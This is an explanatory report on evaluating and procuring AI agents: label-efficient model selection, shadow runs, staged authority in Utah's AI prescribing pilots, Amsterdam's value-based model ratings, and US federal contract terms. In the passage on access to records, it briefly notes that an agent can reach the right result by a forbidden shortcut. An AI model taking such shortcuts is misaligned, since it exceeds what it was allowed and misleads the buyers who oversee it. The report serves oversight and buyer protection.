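A firm may have thousands of past requests but few verified answers to them, since an expert has to write or check each one. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, propose a method called Select-LLM that picks the requests an expert should label. If all the likely winners give the same answer to a request, labeling it won't help to separate them. The method therefore looks for requests on which they disagree:

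1. Every model answers every request, and a similarity measure s compares the answers with each other.
2. Each of the m models starts with a probability of 1/m of being the best.
3. For every unlabeled request, calculate the agreement between the models, which is the sum of P(j) × P(k) × s(answer of j, answer of k) over all pairs of models j and k, where P is a model's current probability of being the best. Each model is also paired with itself.
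4. Ask the expert for the correct answer to the request with the lowest agreement.
5. Multiply each model's probability by exp(s(correct answer, model's answer) / τ), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
6. Return to step 3 until the labeling budget runs out, then choose the model with the highest probability.

The number τ controls how strongly one label changes the probabilities. The method sets τ without labels, using each model's average similarity to all the models' answers as a provisional score.

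With three models and a measure s that is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, the agreement on a request is 1 if all three give the same answer, 5/9 if only two do, and 1/3 if all three differ. The expert therefore starts by labeling a request on which all three differ. If only Model A got it right and τ is 1, Model A's probability of being the best rises from 33% to 58%, and the other two models' probabilities fall to 21% each. Disagreements between Model A and either of the other models now count for more than disagreements between those two.

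Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM using stored answers from 156 models on 23 datasets. They drew between 200 and 1,000 requests from each dataset, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how many labels each method needed to find the best model. Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest of five alternatives on every dataset. The reduction ranged from 14.9% for translating Russian into English to 81.8% for summarizing news articles.

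A buyer can't count on savings of that size, because the researchers had all the correct answers and could see when the method had found the best model. A buyer without those answers can't see this, and the method has no rule for when to stop labeling. Stopping too early can leave the buyer with a much worse model. On grade-school math problems, at the point where Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of draws, one draw in 20 left it with a model that scored at least 14.4% below the best. With random labeling and the same number of labels, that figure was 2.4%. Across all the datasets, though, Select-LLM had the smallest such losses in 64 of 92 comparisons.

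The method also finds the best model only for the requests in the pool. If the insurer's pool has 100 letters, a model may win on them by luck, however the insurer chooses which ones to label. The insurer also can't tell from the labeled requests how good the winner is, because the method picks requests on which the models disagree. It tends to skip requests on which every model makes the same mistake, and the insurer would want to know about those.

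Durmazkeser and colleagues didn't test agents, and they assume that the expert's answers are reliable and that the candidates and requests don't change during the test. Every candidate has to attempt every request before labeling starts. This is cheap for short answers, but running five agents on 460 tasks at $5 per attempt would cost $11,500. An insurer would also need a sensible way to compare two agents' work, such as checking whether they approved the same payment.

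The method could also use a public ranking. For simplicity, it gives every model the same starting probability, but Durmazkeser and colleagues note that a user can enter prior information about the models instead. A buyer could start the leaders of a relevant benchmark somewhat higher, and the labels would correct this if it was wrong.

### What tests before launch miss

Tests on past cases can't show how people will react to an agent. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues watched people try a voice assistant in a car. When it did something only roughly related to a request, the engineers saw a bug, but the user was delighted. Another team learned from a test user that its chatbot sounded patronizing, which nobody on the team had noticed.

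Past cases also go out of date, and a copy of the firm's systems may be tidier than the real ones. A shadow run deals with both problems by having the agent handle current cases alongside the clerks, with nobody acting on its output. The clerks' replies provide a comparison at no extra cost, though an expert should look at the differences, because sometimes the clerk will be wrong. Severe errors may still not appear: if they occur in 0.2% of letters, a run of 1,000 letters has about a 14% chance of containing none.

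Since customers never see the output of a shadow run, the next step is to give the agent a small share of live cases. If the insurer assigns 2% of its customers to the agent at random, it can compare their complaints and reopened claims with those of the other 98%. If clerks chose the cases instead, they might hand over the easy ones. The small share also limits the damage. If the insurer sends 10,000 letters a month and the agent makes a severe error in 1% of the letters it writes, two customers a month would suffer instead of 100.

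### Authority that widens with the record

The insurer can then give the agent more authority as its record improves. Utah's experiments with AI prescribing are a well-documented example. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes its stages:

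| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterward | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

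ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives slightly different details, with one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the third. It also says that throughout the pilot, the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

To reach the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Setting these conditions in advance is good practice, but 100 patients are too few to establish much. If each patient counts once, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would still reach 95% about 6% of the time. Seeing no serious events among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%.

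Sampling in the last stage will miss many errors. If five serious errors occur in a month, a 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. It is therefore important to review every side effect as well, and an insurer could also review every complaint.

An agent's track record can build up slowly, as a pilot in Utah shows. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to ask an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that, under the plan, physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterward. It also cites data published by the radio station KUER, which show 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors, but that rate provides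 little information about the requests the AI didn't complete.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). This full review let the state keep collecting evidence while experts disagreed about the risk.

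An insurer could copy other parts of the state's oversight. Doctronic has to rate how dangerous each disagreement between the AI and a physician could have been. The worst early cases were "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The AI's authority can also be reduced, and slides from the State of Utah list the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot. The slides also report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Matching the reviewers' rate of agreement is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, since two careful physicians may choose differently. But Doctronic's own physicians did the early reviews, and the state has since begun an independent one, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. An insurer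 shouldn't rely on a vendor's grading of its own agent either.

### When to test again

An agent's record applies only to the complete system that produced it. If the vendor replaces the model, or the insurer rewrites the instructions, the insurer should run the old and new systems on the same letters. It should count the letters that only the new system gets wrong separately from those that only the new system gets right. Until it has made this comparison, the insurer should move the new system back at least one stage.

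The work can change too. After a storm, an insurer may get thousands of flood claims that its test hardly covered. It can watch for this by comparing the current mix of letters with the mix in the test. It can also rerun a small fixed set of letters every week to help detect changes that a vendor hasn't announced, and add each month's difficult cases to the next full test.

### Why organizations find this hard

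Few of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed worked as systematically as this. The 19 practitioners came from organizations of all sizes, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Seven used public benchmarks or leaderboards when they first searched for a model, but none ran a broad public benchmark to evaluate a finished product. One practitioner called such tests "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", 15 worked with experts in the field, and only three used AI judges.

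The interviews revealed five main obstacles:

| Obstacle | Practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 10 | A team settled on the measure its members objected to least |
| Defining good work | 13 | A team didn't know whether a score of 40% was good or bad |
| Choosing a method | 13 | Academic frameworks seemed untested in real products |
| Technical limits and lack of staff time | 10 | Employees found test work boring |
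| Turning results into improvements | 17 | Nobody knew what to do about a score of 0.5 |

van der Maden and colleagues call the last of these the results-actionability gap. A poor result may come from the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or a combination of these, and the score doesn't reveal which. One practitioner described presenting problems late in development, only for colleagues to launch the product anyway.

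This gap matters less to a buyer than to a developer. An insurer comparing two finished agents can choose the better one without knowing why the other failed. It can also keep an agent away from large claims without repairing it. A decision rule written in advance would have helped the team with the score of 0.5, if its managers had been willing to follow it.

For teams that build their own agents, van der Maden and colleagues suggest planning the evaluation together with the product, keeping a log of what the team learns, and changing one thing at a time. The study didn't test these suggestions, which come from related research and from practices that seemed to work for some of the teams. Changing one thing at a time also takes a lot of data. If a new instruction improves an agent by 2 points, a test with 50 tasks will rarely detect it, so the team may keep or discard changes because of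 luck.

They also defend vibe checks as necessary for assessing qualities that numbers don't measure. That seems right for deciding what to measure. One practitioner, for example, noted what felt wrong in the output and turned those reactions into explicit criteria. A vibe check is much weaker evidence for choosing between two similar agents, because a few impressive answers can easily hide a 5-point difference.

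The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the practitioners described their own habits. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks, so the sample may also overrepresent people interested in evaluation.

### Are internal tests any better than leaderboards?

Internal tests are also small and noisy, and a team can overfit to them. A test built from an insurer's 100 letters is much less precise than a benchmark with 500 tasks. The insurer may still learn more from its own test, because a precise score is of limited use if the tasks don't match its work.

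A rough calculation shows how the two compare. Suppose the true success rates of the shortlisted agents on the insurer's letters have a standard deviation of 5 points. Any two agents disagree on 15% of letters, so the noise in each agent's score has a variance of about 0.15/(2n). The correlation between the test scores and the true success rates is then

√(0.05² / (0.05² + 0.15/(2n))).

With 30 letters, this correlation is about 0.7, the same as for a noise-free public benchmark that correlates at 0.7 with the insurer's work. With 100 letters, it is 0.88. If the agents are closer together, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the insurer needs about 190 letters to reach 0.7, but the benchmark would probably also predict less well.

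Overfitting is a danger mainly when a team keeps adjusting an agent and checking it on the same letters. The usual remedy is to set some letters aside and use them only for the final decision. The winner's curse affects internal tests too, but a shadow run provides new cases, so it gives a fairer estimate of the winner's performance. Private letters also have the advantage that developers haven't trained on them, though this lasts only if the contract stops the vendor from doing so later.

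An internal test can be too small to outweigh a ranking. With ten letters and a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is only 0.5. An insurer with so few letters should give more weight to a closely related benchmark and use its own letters mainly to look for serious errors.

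## Which procurement practices reduce uncritical reliance on rankings?

Testing agents carefully doesn't help if buyers still pick the highest-ranked one. An organization can make that less likely by how it sets its criteria, writes its contracts and records its decisions. Leaderboard operators can help by publishing more than the ranking. The evidence for these practices varies, so this section labels each one. "Tested" means that a study measured the practice's effect on people's choices. "Plausible" means that the practice addresses a failure that studies have measured, and "recommended" means only that someone advises it.

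### Setting the criteria before looking at the scores

The City of Amsterdam's framework for choosing language models, Grip on LLMs, started from the city's values instead of a list of benchmarks. Samson and colleagues, three of whom work for the city, brought together nine city experts. They included AI project managers, team leads who deploy AI systems, AI policymakers, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer.

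The experts first got an open question about which values mattered most, so that a ready-made list wouldn't steer their answers. They then rated ten values from 1 to 5. Seven of the nine replied. Six gave inclusion the top mark and five gave it to factuality (answering correctly), while cost averaged 3.7. In the discussion afterward, they said they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it is honest about its limits. Honesty, which hadn't been among the ten values, became a separate criterion.

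How the criteria rank depends on whom an organization asks. In a survey of 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, quality and factuality scored far above the other criteria, while inclusion and sustainability scored much lower than they had among the experts. Samson and colleagues used this survey mainly to check that they had missed nothing important, and they recommend giving users more weight next time.

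The framework has six dimensions: factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost, and openness about training data. It also covers two everyday tasks, simplifying and summarizing text. The city left out models whose data-processing terms conflicted with its privacy and purchasing rules, so nobody could be tempted by a high-scoring model the city couldn't use.

None of the 31 models tested was best on everything. Higher quality generally cost more, but a higher price didn't mean less bias. Models' factuality and honesty scores also diverged. To measure honesty, the researchers used 530 Dutch prompts that call for a model to admit a limit, for example because the question rests on a false premise or leaves out necessary information. Various AI models generated the prompts from examples, and the researchers checked, filtered and corrected them by hand. Three AI judges, whose verdicts the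 researchers had compared with human ones, decided whether a model had admitted its limits.

| Model | Factuality rating (1–5) | Honesty rating (1–5) | Prompts where it admitted its limits | Cost (Mistral Small = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 14% | 5.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 4 | 2 | 21% | 3.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 2 | 21% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 43% | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 3 | 41% | 1 |

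GPT-5 had the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score. A city that ranked models by correct answers alone would have picked the one that least often admitted what it couldn't do. The honesty gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is more than ten standard errors, so luck in the choice of prompts doesn't explain it. But the researchers switched reasoning off or to its lowest level, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. All these models are also old now.

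### Rough ratings instead of raw scores

The public overview shows quality on a five-level scale because city staff said that raw scores would push them toward the highest scorer. Samson and colleagues add that a difference of one percentage point rarely matters to a government's decision. Their factuality test couldn't reliably detect such a difference, because it used 100 questions from each of three exams, which gives a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. Even the gap between GPT-5 (76%) and Mistral Large 3 (71%) could be due to chance, and both models get a 4.

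Ratings also have drawbacks. For text simplification, 27 of the 31 models get a 4, which gives a buyer almost no help in choosing between them. GPT-4o admitted its limits on fewer than half of the prompts and still got a 3 for honesty, which looks passable. An overview could prevent that misreading by stating in words what each level means, such as "admits its limits less than half the time".

The experts approved the final overview, but Samson and colleagues don't report testing whether the ratings change what staff choose. A simple test would be to give half of a group the raw scores and the other half the ratings, describe the same project to both, and compare their choices. Until someone reports such a test, the ratings are only a plausible remedy. Samson and colleagues recommend the overview only for drawing up a shortlist, ideally followed by tests on the task itself.

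### What official guidance requires

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-22, requires most US federal agencies to test proposed AI systems "to the greatest extent practicable" and to bring together staff with different kinds of expertise. It covers contracts put out to tender from September 30, 2025, but excludes intelligence agencies, national security systems, and ordinary office software with some AI built in. The memorandum never mentions leaderboards or public benchmarks, so agencies may use them in market research, but they must still test the systems. A July 2026 OECD database entry, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)*, describes these requirements as current.

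The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has added a contract clause for language models. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as a policy that stands until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. It took effect on October 19, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts.

GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. FedTech (2025) reports that agencies can compare the models on performance, safety and suitability for particular uses, and USAi's *Console* page offers them the team's own tests and benchmarks. FedScoop reports that Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told an audience that "every week you have a new model that is potentially outperforming another". He expected the market to take over this work eventually. The free trial has ended, and USAi's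 *Partnerships* page announces a paid service whose rates GSA hasn't yet set. Leaderboards are free, so a fee could push some agencies back toward them.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide. A related NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers uncertainty in benchmark scores, and NIST lists "procurers" among its intended readers. According to GSA, NIST has also agreed to help it "select and interpret benchmarks" and test models in real federal workflows, and the two will write checklists for other agencies.

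Britain and the European Union belong to an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI. The network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), covers how to run automated tests. Buyers of agents also need help with interpreting results and testing agents, which the document does not cover, although many of its practices apply to agent tests.

| Guidance | Does it bind? | Public benchmarks |
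|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Yes, most US federal agencies | No mention |
| GSA's contract clause | Yes, contractors whose contracts include it | Gives the government a right to run its own tests |
| USAi | No | Offers GSA's own tests and benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | Its main subject |
| NAAIMES document | No | Covers running automated tests, not interpreting them |

M-25-22's testing requirement could plausibly help, because measurements show that public rankings are poor predictors of performance on unfamiliar work. But a binding requirement does not guarantee that agencies choose better systems, and the word "practicable" leaves a hurried agency some room to skip the test.

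### Contract terms

A contract can't stop a buyer from choosing by rank, but it can limit how long a bad choice lasts and how much it costs. Five terms address failures that benchmark studies have found, and US federal rules contain some version of each:

| Term | Failure it addresses | In US federal contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test on the buyer's own tasks | A public score may not carry over | Agencies must test proposals where practicable |
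| Fixed version, or a way back | A new version fails on cases the old one handled | M-25-22 encourages it |
| Notice of changes | The system in use is no longer the one the buyer tested | GSA's clause requires it for some changes |
| Access to records | A success rate hides how the agent fails | M-25-22 requires access for evaluation |
| Right to leave | Switching becomes too expensive | M-25-22 requires terms against lock-in |

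All five are plausible rather than tested.

**Acceptance tests.** M-25-22 requires agencies to use data they have defined themselves for independent evaluations. This data should be unavailable to the vendor and as close to real cases as possible. Contracts must also permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without its consent, which keeps the test usable for later versions.

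A private buyer could make payment depend on test results. Suppose an insurer's contract requires an agent to get at least 180 of 200 unseen letters right. An agent with a true success rate of 92% would pass about 88% of the time, and one with a rate of 85% about 3% of the time. If the vendor may try three times with fresh letters, the weaker agent's chance of passing rises to about 8%. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts, for the same reason that private testing of many versions distorts an arena.

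**Fixed versions.** Vought encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before deployment, or that vendors restore the old version if the new one falls short. This is better than freezing a version forever, because newer models tend to break fewer rules and vendors eventually retire old ones. An insurer could ask for a fixed version for a year, then a few months with access to both versions so it can run them on the same letters.

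**Notice of changes.** GSA's clause gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the output less accurate or truthful. As Will describes it, the clause doesn't require notice before the change. An insurer that sends 10,000 letters a month would send about 2,300 in those seven days. The clause also covers only changes for the worse. An upgrade can raise average performance while failing on many cases that the old version handled, and a contractor could honestly regard it as an improvement and report nothing. M-25-22 suggests that agencies consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features, which would help more. Advance notice of every model change, good or bad, would help buyers most.

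**Access to records.** Vendors must give agencies the access and time to complete an independent evaluation. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The memorandum doesn't specifically mention logs of an agent's actions, but buyers should ask for them because an agent can reach the right result by a forbidden shortcut. Useful logs would record every action, the model version and the settings, and the buyer should be able to keep them after the contract ends.

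M-25-22 lists ways to keep switching vendors affordable, including portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and transparent prices. It also suggests favoring vendors that neither impose minimum spending nor offer discounts for exclusivity. GSA's clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, but it caps what the contractor owes for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000, even if removing the system cost $800,000.

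Few buyers have the US government's bargaining power, and even GSA narrowed its clause after more than 75 comments on the summer draft. A small insurer will probably have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but it can compare those terms across its shortlist. When two agents' scores are too close to show which is better, the one with the better exit terms is the safer choice.

### Habits inside the organization

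People often recommend that buyers record the reason for each choice, name someone responsible for it, and compare the winner with the runner-up. All three practices could plausibly help, but each can fail.

Requiring employees to justify their choice of agent in writing can increase reliance on rank, because first place is an easy reason to defend. Rank alone should therefore not count as a sufficient reason, and the form should also require the agent's result on the organization's own tasks, the size of its lead, and the margin of error. If the lead is smaller than the margin of error, the choice has to be justified by something else, such as price.

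A named owner is responsible for receiving the vendor's notices and repeating the test when one arrives. The owner also needs the authority to stop a launch, or colleagues may go ahead despite a bad result. But an owner who fears blame may prefer the famous model at the top of the leaderboard.

Testing the runner-up as well shows how much the first choice's lead is worth. Suppose the first choice gets 184 of 200 letters right and the runner-up 181, and each correct letter saves the insurer $8. The lead of 1.5 percentage points is then worth 12 cents per letter. If the runner-up costs 20 cents less per letter, it is the better buy, unless its errors are more serious. The insurer also has a tested replacement if it has to leave its vendor.

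Besides the mixed team, M-25-22 calls on agencies to periodically compare a system's value with that of alternatives and, where practicable, to decide what would make them stop using it. Setting these criteria at purchase is easier than admitting later that the choice was wrong.

Listing agents alphabetically is the only practice here with a tested counterpart, which comes from college admissions. One study found that when U.S. News & World Report listed colleges alphabetically, their underlying rank had no effect on applications. An organization can do the same with little effort by having one employee list the leading tier of agents alphabetically, with their costs and their results on the organization's own tasks, and having other people choose from that list. However, the study covered students rather than firms, and it showed that rank lost its influence, not that students chose better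 colleges.

Better information doesn't guarantee better results either. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, AI orchestrators given measured success rates made somewhat better choices of helper but showed no clear gain in completed tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that people can also be slow to revise their beliefs about an AI. A single test report may not overcome a strong first impression from a leaderboard, so the insurer should bring new results to each review.

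### What leaderboards could publish

Leaderboard publishers could do some of this work for every buyer. Xu and colleagues want leaderboards to show, beside each ranking, a score corrected for the winner's curse, the probability that each entry belongs at each rank, a range of likely ranks, and tiers. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined, the top tier had more than one entry. A buyer who saw such a tie would have a reason to compare prices. Tiers are a plausible remedy, but while Xu and colleagues found that their corrections are more accurate than the raw scores, they did not test whether tiers change what buyers do. Tiers could also create false precision at their edges, since vendors could advertise a "top tier" place that depends on how wide the publisher made the tier.

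Cost is the addition to leaderboards that users most often request, and several already show it. Seven of the eight researchers interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues wanted it. Sadeghi and colleagues also recommend scores for each kind of task and, for arenas, information about who votes. These recommendations come from a small group of academics.

Complete settings matter because the same model can perform very differently in two configurations. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment that used ten industrial maintenance tasks to compare two ways of giving an agent background knowledge. With a single document lookup, the agent got 50 to 68% of the answers right in 9 to 20 seconds. With a multi-step search, it got about 90% right but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. An insurer might want the quick version for a customer on the phone and the slow one for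 letters that can wait overnight, but a table showing only accuracy would lead it to choose the slow one for both.

The same paper argues that leaderboards with AI judges should include some checks that don't depend on the judge. On 30 maintenance tasks, agreement among the raters was 0.61 when an AI judge did the grading, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a leaderboard published such figures, readers could see how far to trust the grading.

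Patel and colleagues identify about twelve dimensions that matter when an organization deploys agents, and find that no benchmark reports more than four or five. But publishing all twelve could backfire, because Amsterdam's staff already found leaderboards overwhelming, and a confused reader can still sort by the first column. A simple view with tiers and cost, plus a downloadable file of the full results, would serve both managers and analysts.

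Task-level results would probably help most, because a buyer could recalculate the scores for its own mix of work and compare two agents task by task. Huang and Xu and colleagues could question the ranking on SWE-bench Verified only because its results for each problem are public. But publishing the problems themselves lets answers leak into training data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST now runs a program that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle images and text. A leaderboard could keep its tasks secret but publish each agent's result on every task, with a short description of the kind of work involved. An insurer could then pick out the tasks that resemble its work on claims letters without seeing the questions.
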